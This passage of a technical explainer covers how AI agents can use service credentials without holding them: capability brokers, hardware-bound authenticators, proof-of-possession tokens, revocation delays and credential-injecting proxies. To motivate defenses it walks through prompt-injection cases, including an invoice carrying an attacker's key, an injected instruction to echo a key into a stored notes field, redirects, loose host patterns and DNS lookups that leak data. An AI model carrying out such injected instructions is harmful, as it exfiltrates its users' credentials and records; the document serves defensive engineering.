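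If the target can't check proofs, Hartman's proxy checks them instead, so a thief who copies only the agent's pass still can't use it.

### CapSeal: a handle that works in one session

When an agent and its broker run on the same computer, the operating system can identify the agent's process without a signature. In the prototype described in *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026), the agent connects to the broker through a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on one machine. The operating system reports which process is calling, so the agent can't impersonate another program. The broker opens a session for that process.

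The agent then requests a handle, a reference to one permitted kind of action. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the handle allows POST requests to one path on api.example.com, with a body in a set format. If policy allows the action, the broker issues the handle but keeps the API key. To use the handle, the agent sends it over the same channel with the contents of the request. The broker checks the request, adds the key and makes the call itself. It rejects any request in which the agent supplies its own authorization header.

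Each message to the broker also contains a sequence number that must keep increasing, a nonce that no earlier message has used, and a timestamp in milliseconds. The broker accepts the message only if the session is active, the handle is still valid, the message is new and recent, and the agent hasn't exceeded its call quota.

A thief who copies the handle from a log can't use it on another computer, because it works only within the original session and channel. Resending a captured message on the same computer also fails, because the broker has already received its sequence number and nonce. If an attacker takes control of the agent through an injection, the quota limits how many times the agent can misuse the handle.

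Jin and colleagues add stricter limits for SSH, a protocol for running commands on another computer. A program can use an SSH key without reading it if developers give it access to a helper that signs on its behalf. An attacker who controlled the program could also use the helper, and Jin and colleagues argue that this misuse is hard to contain. In CapSeal, the broker instead makes the connection and runs the command. The handle specifies the host, the user name and how the command must begin. Their sample request also limits the command to three arguments and its output to 2,048 bytes.

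The handle also includes the server's expected host key. Every SSH server has a host key that identifies it, and the broker compares this key with the one in the handle. If an attacker redirects the connection to a different machine with the same host name, the keys won't match and the broker will refuse to run the command.

CapSeal relies on the operating system to keep programs apart. An attacker with administrator access could read the broker's memory. Jin and colleagues exclude that case from their threat model. The check on the calling process also can't detect an injection, because a manipulated agent sends its requests from the correct process.

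### Agent Authenticator: passkeys for agents

An attacker who can't steal a credential may try to trick an agent into signing in to a fake service. Passkeys solve a similar problem for people. A passkey is a key pair for one website, often stored in secure hardware, and the browser determines which website each signature is for. A person fooled by a fake login page can't use the passkey there, because the browser has no passkey for that address. An agent can't use passkeys on its own, since a person has to confirm each use.

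*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes an equivalent for agents. Ganesan, an independent researcher, published the design in November. No one has fully implemented it, so there are no measurements of how well it works.

The design treats the agent and every program it launches as untrusted. A separate program, the authenticator, keeps a different private key for each service in secure hardware, such as a laptop's security chip. The runtime, the software that launches the agent, controls the agent's network connections. When the agent contacts a service, the runtime takes the service's origin from the live encrypted connection and gives it to the authenticator. The model can request an action, but it can't choose the origin that the authenticator includes in the signature.

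Suppose an invoice convinces the model that the accounting service has moved to ledger-example.net. The runtime connects to that address and passes the origin to the authenticator. The authenticator has no key for that origin, so it can't sign in, even though the model believes the site is real.

Before the agent can use a key, a person must sign a mandate that lists the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. The authenticator shows these terms in plain language, on the computer or on the person's phone, and the person signs with an ordinary passkey. The challenge the passkey signs is a hash of the mandate instead of the random value a website normally sends, so existing passkey devices would work without changes.

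At sign-in, the authenticator checks that the mandate allows the action. It then signs a record that includes the origin, a new challenge from the service, the action, the mandate's hash and a counter. The service rejects the record if the origin is not its own, the challenge is old, or the mandate doesn't cover the action. If the counter hasn't increased, the service treats the key as cloned and revokes it. If every check passes, the service issues a short-lived DPoP token that works only with the agent's key.

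Some actions need a person's approval each time. If changing bank details is one of them, the authenticator sends a summary of the change to the person's device, and the person's passkey signs a hash of that record, so an attacker can't reuse the approval for a different change. The access token needs a similar limit. DPoP proofs omit the request body, so the service would have to ensure the token works only for the account number the person approved.

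The record also includes a protection level for the agent's key. At level 0, the key is in ordinary software. At level 2, a dedicated security chip protects it, and at level 3, isolated hardware protects both the key and the agent's code. A service could, for example, require at least level 2 before it lets an agent publish software.

Ganesan considers how the design would have fared in five real incidents. The Shai-Hulud worm stole developers' publishing tokens and used them to spread through the software packages those developers maintained. Ganesan expects the design to block this, because the credentials wouldn't work on other machines and a person would have to approve each release. In another incident, a malicious post on GitHub led an agent to publish the contents of private repositories. Tying the token to its holder would not have helped, because the agent was using its own valid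 token. Ganesan relies instead on a mandate that covers only certain repositories, and expects this to contain the damage rather than prevent the attack. These judgments are weak evidence that the design would work, because it exists only on paper.

On a laptop, the main weakness is in controlling which programs may request signatures. Secure hardware prevents the key from being copied, but most desktop operating systems can't prove which program made a request. The authenticator accepts requests only from programs it launched, but an attacker with administrator access could defeat that check. An attacker who manipulates the agent can also misuse the services and actions that the mandate allows without further approval.

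### What services would have to change

| Design | Authorization server | Target service | Agent's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience restriction | Adds the audience to each token | Rejects tokens for other services | States the target when requesting a token |
| Token exchange | Decides who may act for whom and issues the new token | Reads the `act` claim to tell the agent from the user | Supplies tokens for the user and the agent |
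| DPoP | Ties each token to a key | Checks a proof with every request | Protects a private key and signs every request |
| CapSeal | No change | No change | Runs the broker and sets limits for each kind of action |
| Agent Authenticator | Accepts the agent's signatures in exchange for tokens | Registers agents' keys and checks signatures, mandates and approvals | Needs secure hardware, a runtime that controls connections, and a person with a passkey |

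CapSeal is the easiest to deploy because the broker sends the accounting service an ordinary API key. That key is a bearer credential, so anyone who steals it from the broker can use it from anywhere. DPoP can prevent this, but only at services that check DPoP proofs.

Authorization servers can provide part of DPoP's protection before other services support it, by tying an application's refresh token to a key while still issuing ordinary bearer access tokens. Someone who steals the refresh token then can't get new access tokens without the key. This applies to applications that have no login credentials of their own, such as apps on a user's device. Other applications already have to authenticate when they use a refresh token.

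Ganesan tries to reduce the work for services by building on systems they may already have, including token exchange and SSH. If a service supports none of these, the authenticator can get an ordinary token through a broker and keep it from the model, but the service would then have no better proof of who is calling than it has today.

Hartman also describes a possible future token that would combine scope, audience and a DPoP thumbprint with a hash of the agent's original Task Request Envelope. The hash would let an investigator match the token to the request that led to it. Services would have to accept tokens issued by their customers' brokers, which Hartman expects only if CB4A becomes popular enough.

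### What services supported by 2026

Agent software has made more progress on restricting a token's audience than on requiring proof of possession. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting agents to tools and services. The July 2026 revision of its *Authorization* specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires clients to specify the target when they request a token, as the June 2025 revision did (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The 2026 revision also requires servers to reject tokens meant for other services. However, clients still send bearer tokens, and the specification's list of standards does not include DPoP.

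MCP's authorization rules are optional, and they don't apply to local tools that communicate with the agent through standard input and output. Those tools are supposed to take credentials from their environment, the arrangement that exposed LEDGER_KEY. OAuth was uncommon among MCP servers in 2025. Ganesan cites an Astrix Security analysis of 5,205 open-source servers, which found that 88% required credentials, 53% used static API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

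DPoP has seen some adoption in banking and among login providers. According to Semicolony's *DPoP*, a short glossary entry, the open-banking standard FAPI 2.0 treats bearer tokens as inadequate for high-value financial services. The entry also lists Okta and Auth0 as offering DPoP alongside bearer tokens. But most of an agent's usual targets don't check for a key, as Posta pointed out in arguing against minted tokens, so the credential that a broker sends onward is usually still a bearer credential.

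Posta also reports that few login systems or services support the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, a newer method related to token exchange. It lets a company's login system confirm a user's identity to another company's service, so an agent can get a token without the user approving it on a consent screen. The login system and the service must both support the method.

Government guidance favors proof of possession. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write that DPoP can mitigate many kinds of token theft for both people and software. They add that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops passkey standards, is in the early stages of exploring authenticators for agents. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February 2026 concept paper, invited comments on whether to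 tie agents' identities to specific hardware and how to issue, update and revoke their keys.

DPoP was designed for web requests, but some agents also use other kinds of connection. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (Ambekar, 2026) proposes combining the token and the proof in one signed package that could also be sent over MCP and gRPC, a protocol for calls between programs. The May 2026 draft would also let software replace its key without interrupting active sessions.

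## How quickly can access be withdrawn?

The damage from a leaked token depends partly on how long it keeps working. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent pastes a token into a support ticket and an administrator notices ten minutes later. The token will stop working when it expires. Before then, the administrator can revoke access at the broker, which then refuses the agent's requests, or at the accounting service, which then rejects the token no matter who sends it.

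If the agent works through a proxy that checks the broker's current records on every request, revoking access at the broker makes the next request fail, whether the agent or a thief sends it. With a minted token, revoking access only stops the agent from getting another, and the copy in the ticket works until it expires or the revocation reaches the accounting service. Hartman accepts that minted tokens will always have this delay at services that store the results of earlier checks.

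Neither kind of revocation undoes work that the agent has already started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that the agent may have used its token to create another token, or to start a job that no longer checks the original. If the agent scheduled a payment run for Friday, revoking its token on Wednesday may not cancel the run, so someone has to find it and cancel it separately.

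### Why a service can miss a revocation

Some access tokens are only references to a record at the authorization server, so a service has to query the server to find out what each one permits. Others, such as signed JWTs, are self-contained, and a service can check their signature and expiry time without contacting the server. Revoking a self-contained token doesn't change its contents, so it still passes those checks until it expires.

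Token introspection lets a service check whether a token is still valid. The service sends the token to the authorization server, which replies that it is active, usually with details such as its scope and expiry time, or that it is inactive (Richer, 2015, *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*). Each check requires a network round trip and adds load to the server. The service can cache replies to reduce both, but if it keeps them for five minutes, it may accept a revoked token for up to five minutes. Richer notes that highly sensitive services can turn off caching and accept the extra traffic. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes the added delay as acceptable in most cases. Introspection also makes the service depend on the authorization server. If that server is down, the service must either refuse requests or accept tokens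 unchecked.

To stop a token from working, the broker has to notify the authorization server. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a revocation endpoint, an address where an application sends a token to cancel it. If the server replies with code 503, it is unavailable, and the broker must assume that the token still works and try again later. Code 200 means success, but the server also returns it for a token it doesn't recognize, so a broker that sends the wrong string gets the same reply as if it had canceled a live token.

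Servers that follow this standard must let applications revoke refresh tokens, but letting them revoke access tokens is only recommended. The standard also doesn't define how the authorization server should report a revocation to services that check tokens locally.

An administrator responding to a break-in may not have a copy of every token. In *Global Token Revocation*, Parecki (2026) proposes a single request for an authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens and make the user sign in again. This would also disconnect any other applications that rely on that user's tokens from the same server.

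### Sending revocations to every service

With shared security signals, a login system sends services a signed message when it ends a session or revokes access, so they don't have to keep checking. This should spread revocations reliably and almost immediately, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), from the OpenID Foundation, which publishes the Shared Signals Framework. In Ganesan's proposed design, such a message would make the authenticator destroy the agent's keys, so the agent couldn't sign in again.

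A service can receive a revocation message and still fail to act on it. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tested this with Keycloak, an open-source login server, and eight gateways controlling access to files and a database. Keycloak sent each revocation to two receivers, and each receiver passed it on to four gateways. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. Both receivers still acknowledged and stored the message, so the revocation looked complete from Keycloak's side. But the four gateways that hadn't received it allowed all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total.

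The result was the same in all 30 rounds and when the researchers repeated the experiment on separate machines. The share of calls that got through depended on how the researchers divided the calls among the gateways, so it doesn't show how often revocations fail in practice. Once the researchers restored the connection, the gateways blocked every call. In another test, an agent chose its own calls while working on ten tasks, twice each. It made 145 changes after the revocation when the revocation message didn't get through, and none when it did.

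A broker with several proxies has the same weakness if each proxy stores its own copy of the agent's permissions. Liu and colleagues would consider a revocation complete only after every gateway has confirmed that it is blocking access and independent checks show no further changes to the files and database.

### Calculating the exposure window

The exposure window is the time during which a thief can use a stolen token. It ends when the token expires or when a revocation takes effect, whichever happens sooner:

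```
exposure window = min(remaining lifetime,
                      detection delay + propagation delay)
```

The detection delay runs from the theft until a person or monitoring software revokes the token. The propagation delay runs from the revocation until the service rejects the token. The table assumes that the thief copies a new token and sends 100 requests a second.

| Response to the theft | 60-second token | One-hour token |
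|---|---|---|
| Software revokes it after 5 seconds, and the service rejects it 5 seconds later | 10 seconds, 1,000 requests | 10 seconds, 1,000 requests |
| A person revokes it after 10 minutes, and the service rejects it 30 seconds later | 60 seconds, 6,000 requests | 10.5 minutes, 63,000 requests |
| Nobody notices | 60 seconds, 6,000 requests | 1 hour, 360,000 requests |

A person can rarely react to misuse of a 60-second token before it expires, so revoking it early depends on automatic detection. With a one-hour token, even a slow human response shortens the time it can be misused.

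A program can still send thousands of requests in sixty seconds. If each request returns one invoice, 6,000 could be enough to copy a small company's entire archive. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) uses a rate of 10,000 requests a second for a large cloud deployment, and at that rate the thief could send 600,000. Many services limit how fast a customer can send requests, which would reduce these numbers, but changing a supplier's bank details may take only one request.

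Parakhin, an engineer at the login company Okta, proposes limiting how many operations a credential allows instead of how long it lasts. In a simulation, an agent kept making 100 calls per time step after its access was revoked. It made 6,000 more calls with a credential that lasted 60 steps, 500 when the revocation took five steps to arrive, and 50 when each credential allowed only 50 operations. These results follow from the simulation's rules, so they illustrate the arithmetic but are not evidence about real systems.

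The service or a proxy would have to count the operations, because a thief can ignore a counter kept by the agent. The limit also does little before anyone notices an attack, since a manipulated agent can keep renewing its credential. Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could choose the 50 most harmful operations. The overhead is modest, since an agent with a limit of 50 has to renew its credential only once every 50 operations, a rate of 2%.

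### Lifetimes and revocation at AWS and GitHub

On AWS, a broker gets temporary credentials by taking on a role, which is a named set of permissions. The credentials last at least 15 minutes, and according to AWS's *Methods to assume a role*, administrators can set each role's maximum between one and 12 hours. If the broker uses one role's credentials to take on another role, the new credentials last at most an hour.

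An administrator can end these sessions early by adding a rule to the role that denies everything to sessions started before a certain time. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, the "Revoke active sessions" button sets that time about 30 seconds in the future, to cover sessions that start while the rule is still spreading through AWS. If 20 agents share a role, stopping one of them this way also interrupts the other 19, which then need new credentials. AWS's command-line tool may keep trying the old ones until someone clears its cache. A broker should therefore give each agent its own role where possible.

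GitHub lets an application revoke a one-hour installation token early, but the application must use the token itself to send the request. The broker must therefore either keep a copy of every token it hands out or rely on the agent to revoke its own, which a manipulated agent may not do. Keeping copies gives anyone who breaks into the broker more to steal, though each copy works for at most an hour.

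In April 2026 GitHub began moving these tokens to a self-contained, signed format. GitHub (2026) expects the change to make issuing tokens faster under heavy load, but doesn't explain in its announcement how its servers will recognize a revoked token. The signature stays valid after a revocation, so the servers would need to check something else, such as a list of revoked tokens.

### When a broker has to delete a real key

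A broker that hands over a real key has to delete it after the task. If the broker crashes, the service is down, or the broker has lost permission to manage keys, the deletion can fail and leave the key working. The broker should save its list of pending deletions so that it survives a restart, retry any that fail, and alert a person if a key still exists after the deadline.

A key can also keep working after a successful deletion. Leon's *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* describes ten trials in which the security company Aikido deleted a Google API key and then sent three to five requests a second until Google stopped accepting them. This took between about 8 and 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. The deletion reached some of Google's servers much sooner than others, and a minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. A broker therefore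 can't confirm with a single request that a key has stopped working.

Google closed Aikido's report without planning a fix. Shorter delays are possible even at Google's scale, because deleting a service account key took effect in about five seconds and deleting a newer type of Gemini key took about a minute. Leon recommends allowing 30 minutes for the deletion of an ordinary Google API key and watching its usage until then. Even a short delay can matter. Leon cites earlier research by Eduard Agavriloae, who found that deleted AWS access keys worked for about four more seconds, long enough to create new credentials.

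### Leases and refresh tokens

A lease is the broker's record of what it has granted, to whom and until when. Hartman's leases cannot be renewed, so when one ends, the agent has to prove its identity again and submit a new request, which the policy service checks against the current rules. If leases last five minutes and an administrator removes the agent's permission at 10:10, the agent's last lease ends by 10:15 even if nobody revokes it.

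However, a credential can keep working after the broker's lease on it ends, because access lasts for as long as the service accepts the credential. If a broker grants a 60-second lease on an AWS credential, the credential still works for 14 minutes after the lease ends unless the broker also revokes it at AWS.

Short-lived access tokens also offer little protection if the agent has a refresh token. If a thief can use a 30-day refresh token, the remaining lifetime in the calculation is 30 days, even if each access token lasts only ten minutes. This is another reason to keep refresh tokens in the vault. To cut off the agent, an administrator should revoke both tokens, because some servers leave existing access tokens valid until they expire, even after the refresh token is revoked.

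Any other credential that can create tokens causes the same problem. GitHub's software library automatically replaces expired installation tokens, but it needs the app's private key to do so. If the library runs in the agent's sandbox, a thief who copies that key can keep creating one-hour tokens until someone replaces the key.

Vercel Connect, a commercial broker, keeps long-lived secrets with Vercel and lets the agent's code request tokens as needed. Zandi, Sabic and Voytenko (2026) write in *The end of credential sprawl for agents* that one command can revoke a single user's tokens or all tokens. The service that accepts a token still determines how soon a stolen copy stops working.

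### The cost of short lifetimes

A token can expire before a task is finished. GitHub warns about the one-hour limit in the instructions for its tool that creates installation tokens in automated jobs. If the bookkeeper's agent needs 90 minutes to match a batch of invoices, a one-hour token will expire with about a third of the work left. The agent's software should request a new token before then and record which invoices it has finished, so it can resume after a failure without repeating payments or other changes.

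Each renewal also requires the broker to be available. A thousand agents make about 1,000 renewals an hour with one-hour tokens and about 60,000 with 60-second tokens. Vercel charges $3 per 1,000 token requests on its Pro plan, so renewing every minute for eight hours would cost $1.44 per agent, compared with about two cents for hourly renewals.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* suggests a token lifetime of about five minutes, which is a reasonable compromise where the target allows it. If nobody notices a theft, replacing one-hour tokens with five-minute tokens shortens the exposure by 55 minutes. Using 60-second tokens shortens it by only four more minutes and requires five times as many renewals.

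## How does a proxy add the key after the request has left the agent?

An injection proxy is a relay outside the agent's sandbox that adds the real credential to the agent's requests on their way to a service. Despite the name, it is unrelated to prompt injection. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Docker offered injection proxies for agents by late 2026.

The proxy needs extra steps to add the key because the agent's software encrypts each request before it leaves the sandbox. The proxy also has to keep the key from getting back to the agent, since the service can repeat the key in its reply.

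### Following one request

Suppose the bookkeeper's company moves the accounting key to a proxy and sets LEDGER_KEY in the sandbox to a placeholder, a string that no service accepts. The agent's script reads the variable as before and prepares this request:

```
POST /invoices/1042/match
Host: ledger.example.com
Authorization: Bearer placeholder-7f3k
```

The placeholder is needed because some programs won't run without a credential. GitHub's command-line tool, for example, checks for a token before it sends anything. In *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token*, Schmid (2026) therefore sets the token to "dummy" inside Google's hosted sandbox, and the proxy replaces it with the real one.

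HTTPS encrypts the script's requests to the accounting service, including the Authorization line. A relay between them can normally see the host name, which the script sends unencrypted at the start of the connection, but it can't read the request. To change a header, the proxy has to receive and decrypt the request itself, then send it to the service over a second encrypted connection. Engineers call this TLS interception, after the encryption protocol that HTTPS uses.

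TLS is designed to stop third parties from reading or changing a request, so a server has to present a certificate for its host name, signed by an authority that the client trusts. To let its proxy do both, microsandbox, a tool for running untrusted code in isolation, creates a private certificate authority and adds it to the sandbox's list of trusted authorities. When the script connects to ledger.example.com, the proxy generates a certificate for that name, signs it with the private authority and answers in the service's place. The script accepts the certificate and sends its request to the proxy.

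The proxy decrypts the request and compares its host, path and method with the rules. If a rule matches, the proxy fetches the key from a store outside the sandbox and replaces the placeholder in the Authorization header with it. Because the request now contains a real key, the proxy must check the service's certificate as strictly as the script would have before sending anything. It then encrypts the request again and sends it to the service. The reply comes back through the proxy to the script.

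Docker's *Architecture* describes almost the same sequence for its sandboxes, which are small virtual machines on the user's computer. The proxy runs on that computer, outside the virtual machine, and checks whether the sandbox may contact the requested host before looking for a key.

The private authority's signing key must also stay outside the sandbox, because anyone who has it can impersonate any website to a sandbox that trusts the authority. By default, microsandbox uses one authority for all the sandboxes on a computer, but users can supply a different one.

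### Overwriting a header or replacing a placeholder

Some proxies write the key into a header regardless of what the agent put there, while others find a placeholder in the request and replace it with the key. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes both methods. Docker's proxy overwrites the authentication header for services it supports by default, such as GitHub and OpenAI. For other services, users can define a custom secret, and the proxy replaces its placeholder. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes placeholders for programs that read a key from an environment variable, and OpenAI has a nearly identical feature. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* describes rules that set headers.

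| Proxy | How it writes the key | Which hosts can receive the key |
|---|---|---|
| Docker, known services | Overwrites the authentication header | A fixed list for each service |
| Docker, custom secrets | Replaces the placeholder in chosen headers | Exact names or wildcards |
| Anthropic, environment variables | Replaces the placeholder in headers, the body or both | A list chosen by the customer, or any host |
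| OpenAI, environment variables | Replaces the placeholder in a header | Exact names only |
| Vercel | Sets the headers named in a rule | Exact names or wildcards |

Overwriting the header protects against an attack that replacing placeholders does not. Suppose an invoice contains an attacker's key for the accounting service and instructions to upload the company's records with it. The service's host is on the allowed list, so a proxy that only replaces placeholders would forward the attacker's key unchanged, and the records would go to the attacker's account. A proxy that overwrites the header would substitute the company's key, so the records would go to the company's account. CapSeal, the broker that gives agents handles instead of keys, rejects such requests.

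A placeholder works only if the program sends the key exactly as it received it. A program that uses AWS, for example, sends a signature computed from its secret key instead of the key itself. AWS will reject a signature computed from a placeholder. OpenAI recommends keeping keys used for signing in the customer's own application and giving the agent a tool that performs the operation. Programs that check a key's format at startup may also reject a placeholder, although Docker lets users choose one that matches the expected format. Vercel's proxy can't add credentials to Postgres connections, which don't use HTTP.

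### Choosing which requests get the key

When Anthropic's model, Claude, works in a company's Slack channels, its outbound requests go through Anthropic's Agent Proxy. According to Anthropic, the proxy attaches a credential to a request that matches a credential rule. If no credential rule matches but the host is on the allowed list, the proxy sends the request without a credential. It blocks all other requests. An administrator can limit a credential to one host, to paths that start with a given prefix, or to methods that only read data.

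Vercel's rules show how much depends on the last case. The bookkeeper's agent needs to read invoices and mark them as matched, and in Vercel's format the rules could look like this:

```json
{
  "allow": {
    "ledger.example.com": [
      {
        "match": {
          "method": ["GET"],
          "path": { "startsWith": "/invoices/" }
        },
        "transform": [{ "headers": { "Authorization": "Bearer REAL_KEY" } }]
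      },
      {
        "match": {
          "method": ["POST"],
          "path": { "regex": "^/invoices/[0-9]+/match$" }
        },
        "transform": [{ "headers": { "Authorization": "Bearer REAL_KEY" } }]
      },
      { "response": { "statusCode": 403 } }
    ]
  }
}
```

The proxy uses the first rule that matches. A request to change a supplier's bank details matches neither of the first two, so the last rule rejects it with code 403. If the administrator leaves out that last rule, the proxy forwards the request without the key. The accounting service would presumably refuse it, but any data the agent put in the request would already have left the sandbox.

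These rules enforce least privilege even if the key itself allows changes to bank details.

A proxy also has to check that the request is going to the right host. The host name appears once in the unencrypted start of the connection and again in the encrypted request. Large hosting networks serve many customers from the same machines, and some of these networks route requests by the encrypted name. A malicious script can then reach another customer's site by putting an allowed site in the unencrypted name, a technique called domain fronting. Anthropic warns that the proxy in the sandbox for Claude Code, its coding agent, is vulnerable to this by default because it doesn't decrypt traffic. A proxy that adds keys does decrypt the request, so it can prevent the problem. For example, Vercel's customers can add a rule that sets the encrypted host name to the allowed one.

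Docker and OpenAI add keys only to HTTPS requests. With plain HTTP, anyone on the network path between the proxy and the service could read the key.

### When someone changes or deletes the key

If a proxy looks up the key for every request, a replacement key takes effect at once, but proxies often store the key for a while. Anthropic checks for changed or deleted credentials periodically during a session. Docker's proxy can fetch keys from a password manager, and by default it keeps a service's key for 55 minutes, so a change made in the password manager can take almost an hour to take effect. Users can make the proxy fetch the key every time instead.

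In OpenAI's hosted sandboxes, an existing session keeps the old key even after the customer updates the vault. Deleting the stored key doesn't stop a running session either. An administrator who wants to cut off an agent immediately has to cancel the session or revoke the key at the service.

### Can code in Managed Agents read the Git token?

Anthropic's Managed Agents service now keeps credentials away from the code that Claude writes. When the agent calls a tool through the Model Context Protocol, a separate proxy fetches the user's token from a vault and makes the call. For command-line programs, *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes environment variables that contain only placeholders.

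Anthropic's account of Git, a version-control program for sharing code, is less clear. Its engineers wrote that they use the repository's access token to copy the code into the sandbox and then "wire it into the local git remote". A Git remote is the saved address of the shared repository. Developers sometimes put an access token in that address, and Git stores it as readable text in a configuration file. If Anthropic did this, any code in the sandbox could open the file and read the token.

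In *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, outside reviewer hi120ki took the sentence to mean that the token is embedded in the remote, but concluded that code in the sandbox has no way to access credentials. That conclusion would be wrong if the token were in the remote's saved address.

Anthropic's *Managed Agents*, a developer reference that survives in a republished copy, describes the process in more detail. Git commands and GitHub API calls for the attached repository go through a proxy on Anthropic's side, which adds the token after the request has left the sandbox. The token never enters the container, so code inside can't read it. Anthropic's current user guide, *Accessing GitHub*, explains only that Anthropic uses the token to copy the repository and send changes back, and that API responses don't include it. The guide doesn't state where the token is kept.

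Code in the sandbox therefore most likely can't read the Git token. This conclusion relies on Anthropic's own description, but a customer can check it by asking the agent to print the remote's address and search Git's configuration files for a token. If the agent only needs to read the code, the customer should still supply a read-only token.

hi120ki found a different weakness in how the service chose credentials in April 2026. Anyone with API access to a company's workspace could start a session with any vault stored there. Bob could select Alice's vault and read her Notion documents through the agent, without seeing her token.

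### Replies that contain the key

If the accounting service rejects a request, its error message may quote the headers it received, including the real key. If the proxy forwards that message unchanged, the agent can read the key.

The defense is to search replies for the key before the sandbox receives them. When Docker's proxy has inserted a custom secret into a request, it masks that secret in the reply's headers and body. It searches for the original string and three common encodings of it. It also blocks partial replies and replies compressed in a way it can't read. If it forwarded partial replies, a script could request a reply in pieces so that no single piece contained the whole key.

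Docker acknowledges that masking can't catch everything. A service could split the key across two fields, and the proxy doesn't inspect messages sent over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open in both directions. Masking can also make a reply unreadable to the program. The proxy masks only custom secrets, not keys for Docker's known services.

If the proxy replaces placeholders in the body of a request, an attacker may be able to make the agent store the key in the service and read it back. For example, the attacker could inject an instruction for the bookkeeper's agent to write the value of LEDGER_KEY in an invoice's notes field. The script would send the placeholder, the proxy would replace it with the real key, and the accounting service would save the note. When the agent opened the invoice again, it would read the key. The same attack works with any service where the agent can write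 text and read it back.

The proxy should therefore replace the placeholder only in the header where the service expects a key. In August 2026, Docker's *Manage credentials* described a proxy that replaced a custom secret's placeholder anywhere in the request. By December, the proxy replaced it only in chosen headers. Anthropic recommends replacing placeholders only in headers, but by default its proxy replaces them in both the headers and the body. Customers should change this setting to headers only, because Anthropic's proxy doesn't remove keys from replies.

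Some services issue new credentials in their replies. For example, a program might send its stored secret to a login server and receive an access token. The proxy protects the secret on the way out, but the new token arrives in the sandbox in readable form. Anthropic advises customers to make this exchange themselves and store the token in the vault. Docker's proxy can handle the exchange for supported agents and keep the token on the user's computer.

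### Redirects and loose host patterns

A service can answer a request with a redirect, which tells the client to try another address. Suppose the accounting service redirects the script to files.example.net. If the script follows the redirect, its new request goes through the proxy, which has no rule for that host and doesn't add the key, so the other site receives at most a placeholder. But if the proxy follows the redirect itself and copies the headers, it sends the real key to the other site.

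A proxy should either pass redirects back to the script or check its rules again before contacting the new host. Kenney and colleagues also recommend a list of permitted destinations, so that a redirect can't send credentials or sensitive results to a host that isn't on it.

Docker's proxy faces a similar problem with private registries, which store packaged software. A registry can tell a client to get a token from a separate login server, and a dishonest registry could give the address of an attacker's server. Docker accepts login addresses on the registry's own host and a few known combinations of registry and login server. The user must approve any other login address in advance, and the host and path must match exactly, so approval for `/jwt/auth` doesn't cover `/jwt/auth/`.

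The proxy can also send the key to the wrong place without a redirect if a rule's host pattern is too broad. Many hosting companies give each customer a subdomain. If a rule covers every subdomain of such a company, an attacker can open an account there and get the agent to send a request to their subdomain. The proxy will add the key, and the attacker can read it in the server's records.

Administrators can easily misjudge how much a pattern covers. In Docker's rules, `*.example.com` matches api.example.com but not v2.api.example.com, while in Vercel's it matches both. Anthropic warns that `*.amazonaws.com` and `*.googleapis.com` allow every host under those domains, and advises customers to list only the hosts they need, such as their own storage bucket's. Its Agent Proxy rejects any rule that would send a credential to every host. OpenAI doesn't allow wildcards for credentials, which is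 the safest choice but takes more typing.

### Keys in logs

The proxy handles the real key, so its logs can leak the key. A log of complete requests would contain it, and developers often give agents access to logs so the agents can diagnose errors.

A small worked example from ZenML, which makes software for running machine-learning jobs, shows a safer log. The agent's program sends a page request without a key to a test wiki. The proxy adds an Authorization header and records that it did so for that host, but doesn't record the header's value. The test wiki's log shows only the first letter of the key.

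Kenney and colleagues recommend removing authorization headers, cookies, keys in web addresses and signed links from all logs. A signed link is a web address that gives access to anyone who has it. An investigator can still reconstruct what happened from the connection's name, the policy decision and a number that links related entries. But the service also keeps logs, whose contents the customer usually can't control.

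### Closing the routes around the proxy

A request that bypasses the proxy can do harm even without a key. The agent has already used the proxy to read the company's invoices, and it could send them to an attacker over a direct connection, which the proxy's rules and logs don't cover.

Proxies often rely on settings inside the sandbox to direct traffic to them. Blaxel, which hosts sandboxes, sets environment variables such as HTTPS_PROXY, and programs that follow them send their requests through the proxy. An attacker's script can ignore these variables and connect directly, so the network outside the sandbox has to block every other route. Blaxel offers this as a separate firewall setting.

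Docker's *Isolation layers* says that all outgoing TCP connections, including web traffic, pass through a proxy on the user's computer. Docker turns off UDP by default and blocks ICMP, which the ping command uses. It also applies its network rules to DNS lookups, which turn host names into IP addresses, because a lookup alone can leak data. For example, a script that looks up 4021-acme.attacker.example sends the text "4021-acme" to whoever runs the name server for attacker.example.

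Administrators can reopen these routes by accident. Vercel's firewall lets them allow a range of IP addresses, and traffic to that range skips both the host rules and the step that adds credentials. If they allow address ranges but no host names, the sandbox can also look up any host name. Vercel and Managed Agents allow all traffic by default, while Agent Proxy blocks any host that an administrator hasn't listed.

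A direct route can also expose other credentials. Many cloud machines can contact a metadata service, an internal address that gives a machine temporary credentials for its own cloud account. If the sandbox can reach that address, an injected instruction can make the agent collect those credentials, even though the proxy has kept the accounting key safe.

Docker leaves one such route open on purpose. By default, it connects the sandbox to the user's SSH agent, the kind of signing helper that CapSeal avoids, so any process in the sandbox can log in to a server as the user. Docker's network rules still limit which servers the sandbox can reach. Add-ons in Docker's newest format must request the connection, and users who don't need it can turn it off.

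### Testing a commercial vault

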